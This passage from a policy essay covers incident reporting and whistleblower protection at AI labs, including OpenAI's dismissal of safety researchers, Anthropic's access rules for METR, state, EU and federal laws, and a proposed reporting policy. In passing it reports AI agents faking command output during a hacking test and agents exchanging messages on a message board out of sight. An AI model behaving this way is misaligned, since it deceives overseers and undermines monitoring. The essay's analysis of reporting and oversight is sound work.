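If reporting a mistake always gave immunity from discipline, engineers would have less reason to be careful. An engineer who knows that investigators are about to find her mistake could also report it only to protect herself. The lab would then give up the sanction in return for information it was about to get anyway. A lab can limit this abuse by denying immunity for anything it has already asked the person about.

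Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two doctors prominent in the patient safety movement, made the best-known argument for sanctions in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009). They thought medicine had gone too far in excusing individuals, and their main example was hand hygiene. Hospitals had known for years that it prevents infections, and many had trained staff and made it easy, yet compliance rates of 30% to 70% were still common. Wachter and Pronovost proposed penalties for staff who kept failing after a warning, such as losing the right to treat patients for a week. Their conditions for such penalties included good evidence that the practice works, training, the removal of practical obstacles, and a fair audit that staff know about.

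This proposal is compatible with protecting people who report. An auditor finds the failures, so the hospital doesn't depend on anyone's confession. A lab could likewise check automatically which network changes had an approval and penalise people who repeatedly skip approvals, while protecting an engineer who reports her own lapse. A lab would find it harder to meet the condition on evidence, because few safety rules in AI labs are anything like as well supported as hand hygiene. A rule that staff consider pointless is also a poor basis for punishment.

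### Whether OpenAI's dismissals silenced other staff

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, which led to a dispute about whether the remaining staff now say less. Tomek Korbak, one of the three, told The Wall Street Journal that he was hearing from colleagues who were "afraid of raising safety concerns" and of talking to third parties. In a letter quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers said they were concerned that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and left employees "unclear on where they stand". Jasmine Wang wrote that people inside the company were hearing "vague rumors" meant to discredit the three, according to KJZZ.

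OpenAI denied punishing anyone for speaking out. "We have not and do not terminate any of our employees for raising concerns," it wrote in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* (Financial Express). It added that debates about safety and research happen there every day and are "often spirited and highly critical". A research leader had given staff the same assurance in an internal memo before the three fired researchers published their letter.

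Both sides could be right, because OpenAI's denial is about its motive, while a chilling effect depends on what employees believe. Even if all three dismissals were justified, colleagues who don't know the reasons may raise their estimate of *q* and stop doing things that OpenAI would not have objected to.

The public evidence is weak. Korbak's claim is second-hand, and he has an interest in the dispute. Zvi Mowshowitz noted on thezvi that people at OpenAI had not commented, but their silence is equally consistent with fear, ordinary discretion or agreement with the company. He also argued that OpenAI would have endorsed open dialogue whatever it really thought, so its endorsement proves little unless the company also gives something up to show that it is sincere.

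Comparing the number of safety reports before and after the dismissals would not establish whether they discouraged reporting, because OpenAI also paused some work and changed its monitoring in those months. The share of monitor-detected incidents that employees also reported would be better evidence, as would how often staff contacted outside evaluators about work they were allowed to discuss. If safety staff became less willing to report and comparable teams elsewhere in the company did not, that would support the researchers. An anonymous survey would help if OpenAI had asked the same questions before the dismissals. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which could also reveal whether people are afraid to report incidents.

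The comparison needs a long baseline because some staff may already have been cautious. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, recall that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI. The company backed down after press coverage. In January 2026 it dismissed a safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Comparing only September and November 2026 would miss any effect of these earlier cases.

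### Anthropic's rules for talking to METR

In mid-October Anthropic made its limits on talking to outsiders much clearer. It gave six METR employees access to its internal systems and encouraged staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models are off limits.

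This is a sensible way to lower *q*, because an employee who answers METR's question about a failed test no longer has to wonder whether a manager will treat the answer as a leak. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic also cannot veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them in public.

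But the ban on discussing model design limits what staff can report. An Anthropic engineer who had the same worry about unreadable reasoning as the dismissed OpenAI researchers could describe the effect to METR, but perhaps not the design that causes it. She would need another channel to report the design, and the rules for METR do not automatically apply to other evaluators. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks for Anthropic, has narrower access and needs the company's approval to publish.

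### What the law requires and whom it protects

Incident-reporting laws require a company to tell a public authority what happened. Whistleblower laws forbid a company from punishing someone for reporting. Unlike the American and Danish aviation rules, neither usually protects an employee from discipline for her own mistake. If Dana reports that she skipped an approval, a whistleblower law may stop her lab from punishing her for the report, but only the lab's own policy can promise that she won't be punished for skipping the approval.

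| Law | Company's deadline for reporting an incident | Who is protected from retaliation | For what |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Employees | Reporting violations of law; some safety staff can also report a catastrophic danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, with the state's existing labour law | 72 hours, once the act takes effect in January 2027 | Current and former employees and individual contractors | Reporting violations of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public |
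| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Reporting breaches of the act |

#### California

California's SB 53 covers developers that train the largest models, with stricter duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, even if they don't yet understand the cause.

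The definition of such an incident is narrow. It covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face break-in qualifies. Nobody died, but some agents faked the output of their commands, and the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception.

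Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law, such as a company's failure to report an incident. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls this definition "quite narrow". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it probably includes most people whose work relates to safety, but that a court may have to decide. The law does not protect contractors, although labs often use them to test models.

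An employee can report an incident without knowing its cause. According to the law as published on FindLaw, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses a violation or a specific and substantial danger. But the danger has to come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That is hard to judge for someone who has seen a model do something strange and can't explain it. If an OpenAI employee had told the state about the agents' message board in late May, she would probably have struggled to show that it posed a risk that large.

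SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, which covered employees may use if they report in good faith. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the protection against retaliation has a higher standard, reasonable cause. When it is unclear what caused an incident, an engineer who reports an honest hunch can therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if someone reveals her name and her manager punishes her.

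The channel still has useful features. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that the company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and quarterly summaries to its officers and directors. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, which is negligible for a large lab, but an employee can also sue. If she shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove that it would have taken the same action without the report.

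#### New York and the European Union

The RAISE Act requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state, but it leaves staff protection to New York's existing labour law. That law covers people who reasonably believe that an activity poses a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They do not have to identify a broken rule, and a risk to one person can be enough. An engineer with an unexplained but alarming result is therefore better protected in New York than in California, though she usually has to try to tell her employer before going to the authorities.

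The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Under its code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, a developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment.

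The code handles unknown causes better than the American laws do. Its reporting deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, even if the developer can't explain the model's behavior. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, so it can analyze the cause after the first report.

Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. They must have had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true when they reported it, but the breach may be only suspected or likely. The directive doesn't protect people who report a danger that breaks no rule. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI fill part of this gap by promising not to retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks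 from their models.

### The federal bills

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for the AI industry. The main proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to regulators, to Congress or to someone with authority inside the company. An employee who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay. Employers could not force her into private arbitration.

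Sayidali and colleagues prefer the bill to SB 53 because it would also cover dangers that aren't catastrophic. But it would protect reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, not reports of the danger itself. An engineer who tells a regulator about a danger on the day she discovers it might have trouble showing that her company has failed to respond. She would be protected if she reasonably believed that it had, but Congress could avoid that dispute by protecting reports of the danger directly.

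Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That bill stalled in July when a Senate vote to begin debate failed, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports. At the start of December, lawmakers were still trying to attach other measures to it. If the protections don't pass by either route before this Congress ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

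Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report safety incidents nationally but would also replace the frontier safety laws of California and New York. Representative Lori Trahan has since been rewriting the bill to expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

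### Terms of a workable reporting policy

A lab doesn't have to wait for Congress to give its staff better terms. A reporting policy could include these:

- Staff report anything a model did that surprised them, and any safety control they skipped or found open. They don't have to explain why it happened.
- Reports go to a small team outside the reporter's chain of command, which can pause the work. Staff may report anonymously.
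- Someone who reports her own honest mistake or careless habit within three days of recognising it gets no penalty. If she knowingly broke a rule, the most she can get is a written warning.
- These limits still apply if researchers later find that her act caused serious harm. They do not apply to sabotage or to anyone who destroyed evidence.
- Concealing an incident carries a heavier penalty than reporting it ever could.
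- The team replies within a day and tells the reporter what it changed.
- Staff may always go to a regulator. A written list sets out what they may tell outside evaluators, and a named person answers questions about it.

Managers are most likely to resist capping discipline at a written warning for people who report incidents. If an engineer recklessly opens a network and reports it the next morning, a warning may seem too little. The lab could exclude recklessness from the cap, but then everyone who reports an incident would have to guess whether a panel will call their conduct reckless, and that uncertainty keeps people quiet. It is better to keep the cap and use protective measures, such as giving the engineer's network duties to someone else. The lab should also tell her that its promise does not bind a prosecutor or the owner of a server that the model attacked.

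The three-day reporting period has to start when an engineer recognises that something may matter. Someone who adjusted a reward signal in March may have no reason to report it until July, when colleagues begin to suspect that signal. A period that started in March would exclude the people whose information is most useful when the cause is unclear.

### Measuring whether the policy works

A lab can learn little from the number of reports alone, but it can compare them with the incidents its monitors flag. Suppose that in one year monitors flag 60 incidents and staff report 40, including 24 of those the monitors flagged. Staff therefore reported 40% of the flagged incidents. If they report other incidents at the same rate, their 40 reports represent about 100 incidents in all. The next year monitors flag 50 incidents and staff report 56, including 35 of the flagged ones. Staff now report 70%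 of flagged incidents, so the estimated total is 56 ÷ 0.7, or 80. Reports have risen by 40% even though the estimated number of incidents has fallen by a fifth.

This estimate assumes that the two lists are independent, which is never quite true. Both tend to include obvious incidents, so the real total is probably higher and the real reporting rate lower. The lab should leave out reports that staff filed after hearing about an alert.

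A lab can also track what happens to employees who report incidents. If their pay and promotions lag behind those of similar colleagues a year later, staff will notice, whatever the official policy is. Publishing anonymised outcomes, such as "41 people reported their own mistakes and two received warnings", would give employees a realistic idea of *q*.

A lab can use a drill to test whether incident reports reach the right people. Someone files a harmless test report, perhaps about agents exchanging messages where they shouldn't, and the lab measures how long the report takes to reach a person who can stop the run. If it takes weeks, the lab should fix the reporting channel before it changes any penalties.
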